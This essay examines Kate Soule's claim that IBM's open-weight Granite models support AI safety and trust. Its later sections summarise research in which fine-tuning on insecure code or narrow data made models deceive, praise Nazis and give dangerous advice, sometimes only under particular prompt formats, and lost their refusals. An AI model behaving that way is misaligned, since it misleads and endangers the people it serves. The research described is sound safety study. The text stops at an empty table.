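# Kate Soule's case that open-weight models aid AI safety and trust

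## Kate Soule, IBM Granite and the decision to release the weights

Kate Soule is a manager at IBM Research who has led technical product management for Granite, IBM's family of mostly small AI models for business use. IBM publishes the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download them and run the model without dealing with IBM. In podcasts and interviews since 2024, Soule has defended this practice as good business and as the more responsible way to develop AI. Many people dispute that it is more responsible. Some leading developers, including OpenAI, keep the weights of their strongest models private, and critics of open release point out that a company cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded.

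Soule's background is in business. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Kate Soule*, an undated biography, she took a degree in statistics at Cornell, worked as a senior consultant in Deloitte's AI practice, and earned an MBA at MIT Sloan, where she studied ways of explaining AI to people without technical training. In Practical AI's *Optimizing for efficiency with IBM's Granite* (2025), a podcast interview of March 14, she said that she was a data scientist for most of her consulting years, that having no doctorate or research background made her an "odd duck" at IBM Research, and that she was already there when language models took off in November 2022. An earlier IBM biography, on the company's page for Shnitzer and Ou's *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (2023), describes her as a senior manager running business strategy for an exploratory AI research team. She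 is not a safety researcher and does not present herself as one, so she talks about safety as someone who works out what a model is for and how it reaches customers.

It is uncertain whether Soule still holds the Granite post in late 2026. The latest dated evidence is *Kate Soule on Granite 4.0 at IBM TechXchange 2025*, a video that the analyst firm RedMonk published on October 15, 2025, in which she introduced herself by that title. The lab's biography gives the same title. She did not appear on any of the five panels that IBM's weekly podcast, *Mixture of Experts*, released between October 30 and November 27, 2026, but the guests rotate, so her absence is only weak evidence that she has left the post.

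### Weights, openness and the Granite family

Soule explains weights, also called parameters, by comparing them to m and b in the equation of a line, y = mx + b. Fitting a line to a scatter of points means finding good values for m and b, and training a language model is a similar search over billions of values. The values do nothing until a program loads them, which is why she described a model to Practical AI as something like "a big bag of numbers", neither software nor quite data.

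The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send in text, get text back, and usually pay by the amount of text. With an open-weight model, the user has a copy of the weights. Soule told RedMonk that developers value this because they can try a model on a laptop at no cost before they commit.

She usually calls Granite "open source", but a stricter use of the term also requires the training code, and either the training data or detailed information about it. IBM claims to offer somewhat more than the weights. Its *Granite trust, safety and security* contrasts Granite with "open" models whose makers release nothing else, and cites the company's disclosure of training data sources and methods, though that is less than releasing the data itself. The Open Source Initiative maintains a definition of open-source AI. In a thread on its forum, *IBM's Granite and contributions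 to LF AI & Data*, a contributor noted that Granite 4.0 qualified as a "Class III Open Model" under a separate grading scheme, and that the description of its status did not mention the Initiative's definition. The safest description of Granite is probably "open-weight, with more documentation than most".

IBM announced the open release of Granite in May 2024, starting with models that write and repair code. Constellation Research reported in *IBM open sources Granite models, integrates watsonx.governance with AWS SageMaker* that these models had between 3 billion and 34 billion parameters. General language models followed that October as Granite 3.0. CIO Dive reported that they came with Granite Guardian, a guardrail model that checks another model's inputs and outputs. The latest version at the time of the Practical AI interview was Granite 3.2, which IBM (2025) had announced two weeks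 earlier. Granite 4.0 followed in October 2025. Its largest model had 32 billion parameters, of which 9 billion were active at once. IBM advertised Granite 4.0 as the first open-weight family certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI.

IBM released Granite 4.2, its current generation of language models, on August 25, 2026, according to IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), the documentation for the middle model of three. The models have 3 billion, 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and all are under the Apache 2.0 license. The Granite family also includes models for images, speech, document search and forecasting, which IBM numbers separately. For example, Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026), a Japanese site's notice of December 2, covers Granite Vision 5.0. Not every Granite model is under the Apache license.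 IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* announced two small speech models, one of them for non-commercial use only because IBM had trained it on restricted data.

None of these is a frontier model. Soule told IBM's own news outlet, in an interview about version 4.0, that complex reasoning would always need much bigger models and that Granite's business was "bread-and-butter enterprise skills". She expects customers to use Granite alongside larger models from companies such as Anthropic and Mistral. IBM therefore decided to publish small models for office work, and its choice does not settle what a developer should do if its model could do far more damage in the wrong hands.

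### Open or closed

On Practical AI, host Chris Benson asked why Granite had an open-source license, saying he had heard strong arguments on both sides. Soule answered that IBM had made the decision at two levels. The first was whether to release the weights at all, which would let people use the model even if they never spent "a dime with IBM".

She said yes for two reasons. First, IBM believes in open-source ecosystems, and a large part of its business depends on Red Hat, a company it bought that sells open-source software with guarantees for large organizations. Second, IBM felt that "open AI" was "a far more responsible environment" for developing and incubating the technology. When Benson checked, she confirmed that she meant open-source AI, not the company OpenAI.

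That was her whole argument about responsibility in that answer. It is a strong claim, since she was speaking of "this technology as a whole" and not just Granite. But she did not explain what makes the open environment more responsible or whom it protects, and she only implied that she was comparing it with closed development.

Her other remarks help fill the gap, though most of them concern quality. Later in the same interview she said that IBM's software comes out "so much stronger" when it is built within an open ecosystem. Her best example does concern safety. She said that IBM did not invent guardrail models and could build Granite Guardian because other people had published theirs. Seven months later she told RedMonk that the open community brings a diversity of thought that closed development lacks. In the same answer she praised the big closed labs for "really amazing and exciting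 things", which is hard to reconcile with a view that they work much less responsibly. Perhaps she had softened her view, or was being polite about companies whose models IBM's customers also use.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had made the argument more fully in May 2024. AIwire (2024) reported him saying that openness means "more eyes on the code, more minds on the problems", and that open source is a great way to get competition, innovation and safety together. He wanted to do with AI what open source had done with Linux, the free operating system on which Red Hat built its business.

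The argument relies heavily on the comparison with Linux, which Soule's own description of a model weakens somewhat. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the faulty lines, write a correction and send it in, which improves the next version for everyone. Nobody can read a model's few billion numbers that way, or send IBM corrections to them. Outsiders can still make real contributions by reporting bad behavior, building tools, publishing their own altered versions and passing on ideas, as happened with guardrails. But these contributions reach the original model only if IBM acts on them the next time it trains one.

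### The choice of license

The second level of the decision was the license. Soule observed that developers kept writing their own, such as Google's Gemma license and Meta's Llama license. She could see why, since a model is neither code nor data and existing licenses did not obviously fit. She also said that language models carry potential risks different from those of software or data, and that a developer might want to "solve for" them with a license.

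Soule said IBM wanted a "no nonsense license" for Granite that would encourage the broadest possible use "without any restrictions", and it chose Apache 2.0 because so many people already use and understand it. She also said IBM expects customers to take a small model and customize it, and a company that has put work into doing so will not want someone else's restrictions on the result.

The license text supports most of her claims. The Apache Software Foundation published version 2.0 in 2004, for software. It grants everyone a free and irrevocable right to use, copy, change, sell and pass on the work, together with a license to any of the contributors' patents that the work would infringe. A user who brings a patent suit over the work loses that patent license. Anyone who passes the work on need only include a copy of the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed.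 They may put their own changes under different terms, which is the freedom Soule had in mind for customers. The work comes "as is", without warranty, and the contributors accept almost no liability for harm from its use. The license does not limit what people may use the work for.

By choosing the Apache license, IBM gave up the ability to forbid particular uses, which a custom license would have allowed. A clause against fraud will not deter a fraudster who downloads the model, especially when nobody can see what he does with his copy. Such clauses are more likely to restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, which might otherwise use the model in ways the developer thinks reckless. Soule raised the idea of managing risk through a license, and gave simplicity and adoption as the reasons for declining it. She did not argue that such clauses fail. When safety came up again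 in the interview, she described layers of technical protection around the model, including Granite Guardian.

IBM's own website also qualifies the phrase "without any restrictions." In the legal notes on its *Granite* product page, IBM states that Granite users may not use the models to generate output that violates anyone's copyright. Apache 2.0 contains no such term. IBM's restriction appears next to its promises to paying customers about copyright claims, so it may be meant chiefly for them, but IBM addresses it to "all" users and does not explain how it would bind someone who only downloaded the weights.

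Soule's two questions, first open or closed and then which license, have also become harder to answer in that order. In November 2026 Microsoft introduced what it calls licensed weight models, which IBM's podcast presented as a middle ground between open and closed. The license largely determines how open such a model is.

### What IBM stands to gain

IBM had plenty of reason to publish Granite even without the argument from responsibility. Soule said on Practical AI that any company in this position has to look at what it is spending and ask why it would give the result away. IBM's long experience with open source made it easier to present the business case to its leadership, which was supportive.

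Red Hat makes money from free software by charging customers to stand behind it. Granite fits the same pattern. A person who downloads the weights under Apache 2.0 gets no warranty, but IBM's standard contracts protect customers against intellectual property claims over the models it develops, with no cap on IBM's liability. The free weights attract users, and IBM can then sell them these assurances. Soule did not spell this out for Granite, but it follows closely from what she said about Red Hat.

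IBM also benefits internally from Granite. Its research division, which according to Soule has no profit-and-loss account of its own, develops one set of models for many products, including the watsonx AI platform and a Red Hat version of Linux for AI work. She also said that some 60,000 IBM consultants were using assistants built on Granite. In April 2026 IBM put its AI platform, agents and assistants at more than $1.5 billion, as Millward (2026) noted in *In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'*. It is unclear how much of that depends on open weights. When the first models came out, SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted a Gartner analyst, Arun Chandrasekaran, who welcomed the transparency for clients but asked whether IBM could make money from the opportunity.

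Soule could still be right and sincere, since a company can profit from doing the responsible thing. Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for Granite, freely described IBM's openness about its training data as a sales pitch in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. But IBM would have wanted its product lead to call open release responsible whether or not it was, so her saying so is weak evidence that it is.

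Some of Soule's interviews are more independent of IBM than others. IBM paid for the RedMonk video, and the interview about Granite 4.0 ran on IBM's own site. Practical AI is an outside show, as is Lopez Research's, where the analyst Maribel Lopez questioned her about governance and safety that same month (*IBM Granite Models with Kate Soule*, 2025). Benson, the Practical AI host, was friendly, though, and did not ask her to defend the word "responsible".

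Soule has been a guest on *Mixture of Experts* since at least its episode on Granite 3.0. IBM attaches a notice to the show that the opinions are "solely those of the participants" and do not necessarily reflect the company's, so her comments there are her own. On *Practical AI*, she mostly said "we" and "IBM", and was reporting a corporate decision that Krishna had publicly defended ten months earlier.

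## Scrutiny: what outsiders can check in an open model

Soule's claim that open development is more responsible depends partly on outsiders being able to check what a company has made. A developer can publish the weights, so that anyone can test the model and look inside it as it runs. It can also publish how it made the model, including where the training data came from, so that people can judge what went into it. Soule tends to treat these as one practice because IBM does both, at least in part. But many companies do only one, and her best-known argument about trust supports publishing how a model was made much more than publishing its weights.

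### What the weights make possible

Outsiders can also test a closed model by sending it questions through the developer's service, but the developer can limit the number of questions, close an account, or replace the model between tests. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the same test as often as they like on a model that never changes, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.

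Outsiders who have the weights can also inspect a model in ways that questioning it doesn't allow. A language model answers a question through a long series of calculations, which produce intermediate numbers that ordinary users never see. Someone running the model on their own machine can record and change those numbers.

IBM researchers built vLLM-Hook, a tool for debugging open-weight models. It plugs into vLLM, a program for running language models. IBM's undated article *A new way of debugging open-weight models* gives an example from Irene Ko, one of the tool's developers. An imaginary bank has customized Granite 4.1 to help its staff recommend the bank's products, but 1% of the time the model names a rival bank's similar-sounding product. The bank loads examples of the mistake into vLLM-Hook, which looks for the connections inside the model that seem to cause it and can then apply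 a correction. Ko said there was "almost no additional cost".

A customer could not do this with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the example shows a benefit that depends on having the weights. But it is only an illustration, and IBM gives no figures for how often the tool finds the real cause of an error, or how often fixing one mistake creates another. The bank also already knows what is wrong. A fault that nobody had noticed, such as a bias against some customers, would be harder to find because someone would first have to think of looking for it.

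No one can read a list of training sources off a model's weights. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorized, but this recovers only fragments of the training data. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer to tell them what went into a model.

### The blender argument

Soule explained why this matters to customers in *Scarlett Johansson, FMTI and Think 2024*, a May 2024 episode of IBM's podcast *Mixture of Experts*. Her colleague Armand Ruiz, a vice president for IBM's AI platform, had just said that companies mix their own data into a base model, so they need a base they can trust. Soule added that the data all "goes into a blender", so nobody can trace a model's answer to either the customer's data or the developer's. Customers who add their own data therefore inherit a history they don't control, including any "baggage" and hidden problems.

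A hospital might fine-tune a model on carefully vetted records. If the developer originally trained the model on pirated books or abusive forum posts, traces of that material could still appear in the model's answers.

Soule applied the argument both to fine-tuning and to systems that look up a customer's documents and give them to the model along with the question. The argument is stronger for fine-tuning, which changes the weights learned in the original training, so the two influences mix. A looked-up document stays separate from the weights, and software can show which passage the model received. Ruiz described such an IBM feature later in the episode. "Blender" is too strong a word for document lookup, but Soule's point still partly applies, because a citation doesn't prove that the model relied only on the cited passage.

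If customers can't separate the ingredients afterward, they need to know beforehand what went in. A developer can tell them by publishing a good account of its training data, even if it keeps the weights private. Publishing the weights without such an account can leave customers knowing almost nothing about the data. The blender argument is therefore a reason to choose a developer that documents its data, whether its models are open or closed.

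### How the transparency index works

Soule was on the podcast to explain the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on. The newest edition came out in December 2025, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes how it was produced.

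They first wrote 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and set a standard for what counts as a sufficient answer to each. The indicators fall into three groups:

- **Upstream (34 indicators)** covers what went into the model, such as the largest sources of data, the computing power and energy used in training, and the cost.
- **Model (30 indicators)** covers the model itself, including its design, its abilities, the risks the developer tested for and the safeguards it added.
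- **Downstream (36 indicators)** covers what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the developer forbids, and how it handles reports of misuse.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on its flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each answer one or zero. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could clarify or add to their answers. Scores were almost ten points higher on average afterwards.

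Each indicator is worth one point, and the final score is the total out of 100. Releasing the weights earns one point, as does publishing a log of changes to the model.

### Granite's scores, and whether openness brings transparency

In May 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) ranked Granite fourth of 14, with 64 points against an average of 58. Soule was especially pleased with its upstream result. But the index counted IBM among the closed developers, because customers could reach the Granite model it scored only through IBM's service. IBM began releasing Granite weights that same month, too late to affect the ranking, so open weights did not contribute to the result Soule celebrated.

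Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that IBM scored 95 in the newest edition, the highest score in the index's history. The average was 41.

| Company | Model scored | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 |
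| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 |

The median open developer scored 32 points, slightly below the closed median of 37. The five open developers had a higher average than the eight closed ones, 50 against about 35, which seems to support Soule, but IBM and AI21 Labs raise the open average considerably. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, all scored below OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by four members of the index team, warns readers not to assume that a company that releases weights will be open about its practices.

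Changes within companies also don't settle whether openness and transparency go together. Between the two editions, IBM's flagship went from closed to open and its score rose by 31 points, while Mistral's went from open to closed and its score fell by 37. Those changes fit such a link, but AI21 Labs also went from closed to open and lost 9 points, and Meta stayed open and lost 29. All these changes are only rough guides because the researchers rewrote most of the indicators between editions.

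A company's customers may affect its score more than its release policy does. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know more about a model because they take on its risks when they build it into their own products. This is close to Soule's blender argument, and it explains Writer's high score as well as IBM's.

### What a high score leaves out

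The index measures whether companies share what they have built and how far they have tested it. Soule said on the podcast that it does not try to show that a model is unbiased, or that a high score means the model is safe.

For the indicator on risk testing, IBM published Granite 3.0's results on a test called ATTAQ, on which higher scores are better. The scores ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. IBM earned the point for testing before release and publishing the results, regardless of the scores.

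Still, IBM was the only company to publish a risk evaluation with the code and prompts outsiders need to reproduce it. Because the weights are also public, a skeptic can run IBM's safety test on IBM's model without asking anyone. This is the best case for joining open weights with open documentation, as Soule does, since people can use the weights to check a precisely documented claim.

The podcast's host, Tim Hwang, worried that business buyers would want a simple yes-or-no verdict on whether a model was transparent. Soule agreed that there would be pressure for a "rubber stamp" once regulation arrived, and she warned of a similar risk, that companies would start optimizing for a few measures. She answered that researchers must keep updating what they mean by transparency and safety as the technology changes. When every company meets the old standards, attention can move to newer problems.

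The 2025 edition roughly followed this advice. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. But the researchers also gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the samples' format. Soule was one of four IBM contacts whom the researchers thanked for engaging with the project.

None of this means that IBM cheated, since information published to win a point, such as energy use, is still public. IBM also disclosed that one Granite 3 model had cost about $10 million to build, and Writer was the only other company to give such a figure. Other points required less disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which reproduces the company's answers, shows that IBM earned three points on human-made data by stating that it had acquired no new data of that kind. But IBM Research, in its own account of Granite, describes working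 with one outside firm to collect safety data and using examples written by people at another. The two accounts may concern different versions or add-ons, but a reader of the index has no easy way to tell.

The new questions also helped IBM in some places. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company's report for the earlier edition, shows that IBM earned no points for disclosing the copyright status of its data, the data's licenses, or whether the data contained personal information. The 2025 edition has no separate indicator for any of these. The new test was harder overall, since most companies' scores fell, but because the questions changed, IBM's rise from 64 to 95 does not precisely measure how much more it disclosed.

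Soule was too optimistic about the rest of the industry. In 2024 she saw "safety in numbers" and expected that as some companies disclosed more, others would gain the confidence to follow. In the next edition, scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, which harder questions alone can't easily explain.

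### What IBM keeps back

IBM does not release Granite's training data, citing the licenses on some of it. It names the datasets and links to the publicly available ones, but some of those it compiled itself are not public. The only outsiders with direct access to the data are staff at Red Hat, which IBM owns, and Schellman, an auditing firm.

Stanford HAI nevertheless credits IBM with disclosing enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. That is generous, because the indicator requires only a list of the data available from public sources or other companies and doesn't cover data the developer made itself. An outsider could rebuild much of the collection but not all of it. IBM has also published its recipe for GneissWeb, a filtered collection of web text that IBM Research says contains 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words.

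The blender argument also applies to IBM. IBM discloses that it generated some of Granite's training data with other companies' models, including Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Granite may therefore have inherited something from whatever Mistral and Microsoft used to train those models, and only those two companies know everything that went into them.

IBM lost just five points in the 2025 index, and two of them matter for anyone checking its claims. Like every other company, it did not disclose how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model's abilities. A model that has already seen the questions can look better than it is. IBM and the other companies also gave outsiders no way to reproduce their tests of the safeguards trained into their models. IBM's other three lost points concerned usage, impact and the acceptable use policy.

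The score is also for an older model. Stanford assessed Granite 3.3, and several of IBM's answers were about Granite 3.0, while the current language models are version 4.2.

### Class III, ISO 42001 and signed weights

Among other credentials, IBM cites Granite's Class III rating under the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme that grades models by which parts the developer publishes. IBM calls the rating "an achievement not met by many model providers", but Class III is the lowest of the framework's three classes. It requires the final weights, the model's design, and documents such as a technical report, test results and a description of the data. Class II adds the code for training and testing, and Class I adds the training data itself. Class III is therefore a real standard for documentation, but it falls short of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires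 the training code.

IBM's ISO 42001 certificate shows that Schellman, an outside auditor, examined how the company manages the development of its Granite language models. Schellman saw training data that the public can't see. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's answers, so the certificate doesn't show that the auditor found any particular model safe, and a well-run organization can still release one with serious faults.

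IBM also signs its weights cryptographically, so a user can run a program to check whether the downloaded files match the ones IBM signed. This helps protect against altered copies from other websites, though IBM describes the feature as experimental. The signature gives no information about how the model behaves, and it is little help after a customer fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning changes the signed weights.

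### The comparison with open-source software

IBM made its fullest public case for scrutiny in April 2026, after Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, responded in *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026). He called restricting access to powerful systems an "understandable instinct" but argued that AI was becoming infrastructure that other systems depend on, and that no single company could foresee every failure or attack. At that scale, he wrote, security improves "more often through scrutiny than through concealment", which he called the lesson of open-source software.

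Like Krishna two years earlier, Thomas relies on the history of software. He gives no example of outsiders finding and repairing a serious flaw in an open-weight model.

One weakness of the comparison with open-source software is that nobody can read weights like code. Another is that few people can retrain a model. In *What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025), a collection of views published by Red Hat, Jason Brooks pointed out that anyone with a laptop can rebuild Linux after a change, but only a very large organization has the resources to retrain a language model from its data. He compared working from finished weights to buying a car with "the hood welded shut". His colleague Erik Erlandson wrote that open weights don't fully provide transparency or reproducibility, and that people would also need the data and training methods to audit a model for bias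 and safety.

Brooks still saw some use in open weights, since people can audit a model by running it. Tools such as vLLM-Hook may also let them see a little of what happens inside the model. But outsiders who find bad behavior this way often can't tell what caused it or be sure that a repair has removed it.

Thomas's point that no company can foresee every failure is valid without the comparison, but it supports having many testers, and closed developers can bring in outside testers too. Wan and colleagues found that five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and three of them, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, had closed flagship models. But those companies choose their testers and decide what those testers may see. When the weights are public, a researcher the developer would never have hired can examine the model and publish what she finds.

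## Customization: what users gain and what it does to safety training

Soule told Practical AI that "the true value in generative AI" comes from taking a small open model and building on it. This often means fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. But as Soule has acknowledged, fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, even when the user doesn't intend this.

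### The case for small models

Her case for small models is largely about cost. She said IBM chooses Granite's sizes to suit the hardware customers already have, so some models run on a laptop and others on a single graphics chip. She told Lopez Research that smaller models are also easier to customize. One Granite 4.0 model with 3 billion parameters needs only four gigabytes of memory, according to IBM, and would fit on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

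A company that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send its documents to anyone else, which IBM makes a selling point of Granite 4.2. The Apache license also lets users keep their customized versions to themselves. A private contract can also keep data in-house without public weights, but the company has to negotiate it. In May 2024, for example, IBM's Armand Ruiz said that customers could run Mistral's commercial models on their own premises through IBM.

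On Practical AI, Soule estimated that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer could handle about 80% of uses. She based the number on the "eighty twenty rule", a general rule of thumb, and cited no survey of how companies use language models. The estimate probably reflects the market IBM is aiming for more than anything IBM has measured. She also expected less business value from the uses that need bigger models. But fewer uses aren't necessarily less valuable, since one difficult task may be worth more to a bank than thousands of email summaries.

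There is decent evidence that small models are catching up with older, larger ones. Soule said that Granite's 2-billion-parameter model beat Meta's much older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on numerous tests. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 matches or beats an earlier 32-billion-parameter Granite model. These results show that small models can do more than they used to, but they don't show what share of the work small models can do.

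Another result in the same article suggests that her estimate depends heavily on customization. IBM had its 3-billion-parameter model judge whether text met a set of requirements. The model scored 51% with instructions alone, on a measure where guessing would score about 50%, and 84% after IBM added a small component trained for the task.

Soule was still making the same case as 2026 approached. In *Gartner® recognizes IBM as the company to beat*, an IBM marketing piece, she and Gauthier wrote that small, efficient and open models would be crucial to successful AI projects.

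### Whether open models have a ceiling

All this assumes that companies will keep publishing good models. In the May 2024 podcast episode on the transparency index, host Tim Hwang raised the argument that training would eventually cost too much for any company to give the result away, which would limit how good open models could get. Soule replied, "I don't buy that argument," according to Learning Library's unofficial transcript, *Voice Rights, Transparency Index, Watsonx*.

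She gave two reasons. The first was that bigger models were bringing diminishing returns, and most of the economic value would come from the smaller ones that people use every day. The second was that the long first stage of training accounts for most of the cost, while the open community was making its best advances in the much cheaper stage that follows, when developers shape how the model responds.

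But she conceded that "you need big models to make good small models", and called this a "hidden curse". IBM itself generated some of Granite's training data with other companies' models, which supports her point. If companies stopped releasing large models, the small ones might eventually get worse too. Companies have not stopped so far. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, used an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family with 397 billion parameters.

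### What became of InstructLab

IBM and Red Hat started InstructLab in 2024 so that outsiders could improve a model together. Normally, people who fine-tune an open model each end up with a separate copy, and their improvements are never combined. Red Hat (2024) proposed using community contributions to build regular new versions of a shared model. Contributors could try a rough version of the process on a laptop, and Red Hat said that IBM would donate and maintain the expensive hardware for the actual retraining. Soule hoped the result would be a better model that "benefits from the world working together".

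The project would have brought open models closer to Linux, where outsiders' improvements routinely reach the original.

On September 2, 2025, InstructLab's maintainers announced that they would split the project into separate components, mainly as a toolkit for tuning models, to make it easier to maintain. They have since archived the core software, the community repository and the shared collection of contributions. A Red Hat team still maintains the tools for generating training data and training models, so a company can use them to customize its own copy of a model. The shared model that everyone improves seems to have been abandoned, so Soule's argument now relies on what each user can do alone.

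### The emergent misalignment experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment that made customization look riskier. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and never warned the user about them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later reused this dataset at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

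The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight one.

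Betley's team also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational set, kept the insecure code but had the user openly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. Since the educational set contained the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the original misalignment. Betley's team suggested that the apparent intention mattered, since hiding a flaw in someone's program implies malice but giving a teacher an example doesn't.

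The rate of bad answers varies with the model, the training data and the questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, finance or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts on other subjects.

### Soule's reading of it

Soule discussed the paper that same week in the IBM podcast episode *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BeeAI agents, Granite 3.2 and emergent misalignment*. She said she "wasn't surprised at all", because fine-tuning puts a model in "a much more brittle space" where its safety training breaks more easily. In her summary of the controls, any fine-tuning broke some of the safety training, the educational version left most of it intact, and training on malicious code "totally wiped out" the rest.

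She was right that the stated purpose of the data made a large difference. But the original study found no broad misalignment after training on the secure or the educational code, so it didn't support her claim that any fine-tuning does some damage. "Totally wiped out" also seems too strong, because most answers in the later experiments were not misaligned.

Her explanation is less convincing. She said safety training teaches a model to say "I can't help you", and that a model trained to ignore this refusal in one area will easily ignore it in others. But the requests in the harmful set were for ordinary programming help, which the model had no reason to refuse. A cautious model would be more likely to refuse the educational requests, which openly asked for insecure code, yet training on those did less harm.

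Wang and colleagues tested an explanation close to hers. They took a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on bad advice. It became roughly as misaligned as the ordinary version did, so overriding refusals can't be the main cause of the misalignment.

They proposed instead that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, including villains. Training on sabotaged code or bad advice strengthens the villains, because a villain would give such answers, and the model picks up the villain's other habits too. Inside GPT-4o, they found a numerical pattern that was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment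 with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. By strengthening single patterns, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Later evidence partly supports Soule's summary of the controls. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training data, with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind, and training on secure code left GPT-4.1 almost unaffected under either wording. Training on the educational set can therefore cause misalignment that the standard questions miss, at least in one model.

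Hidden damage is a serious problem for a company that tests its customized model before using it. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when they told it to format its answers as Python code.

Repairs have a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, but the coding format still led to bad answers, though only 0.41% of the time.

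### Losing safety training by accident

Few customers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code. They are more likely to fine-tune it on harmless data, such as their own support conversations, and find that it now agrees to harmful requests it used to refuse. This loss of refusals is a different failure from emergent misalignment. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

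Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safety training. In one experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after fine-tuning on harmless data. Soule's warning about brittleness is reasonable, but customers can't know in advance whether a particular round of fine-tuning will damage a model's safety training, so they have to test for it.

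### Adding parameters instead of overwriting them

As a remedy, Soule proposed no longer overwriting the original weights. She said fine-tuning's "life is limited", a change from the previous May, when she had praised the open community's work on it. She expected newer designs to let customers add parameters on top of a model, which would preserve more of its original safety training and let them add further safety training.

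A common technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, already does something like this. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a table of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, B and A. The model then calculates with W plus their product, BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B and A with a width of 32 together contain about 262,000, less than 2% as many. The additions are called an adapter, and removing them restores the original model exactly.

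But adapters don't reliably protect safety training while they are switched on. The model uses the sum of W and BA, and a small addition can change its behavior a lot. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) cites several studies in which LoRA weakened safety training.

The broadest test of emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models, always with adapters, on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the increase in bad behavior divided by the largest possible increase, so a model that misbehaved 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterward would score 0.5.

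| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
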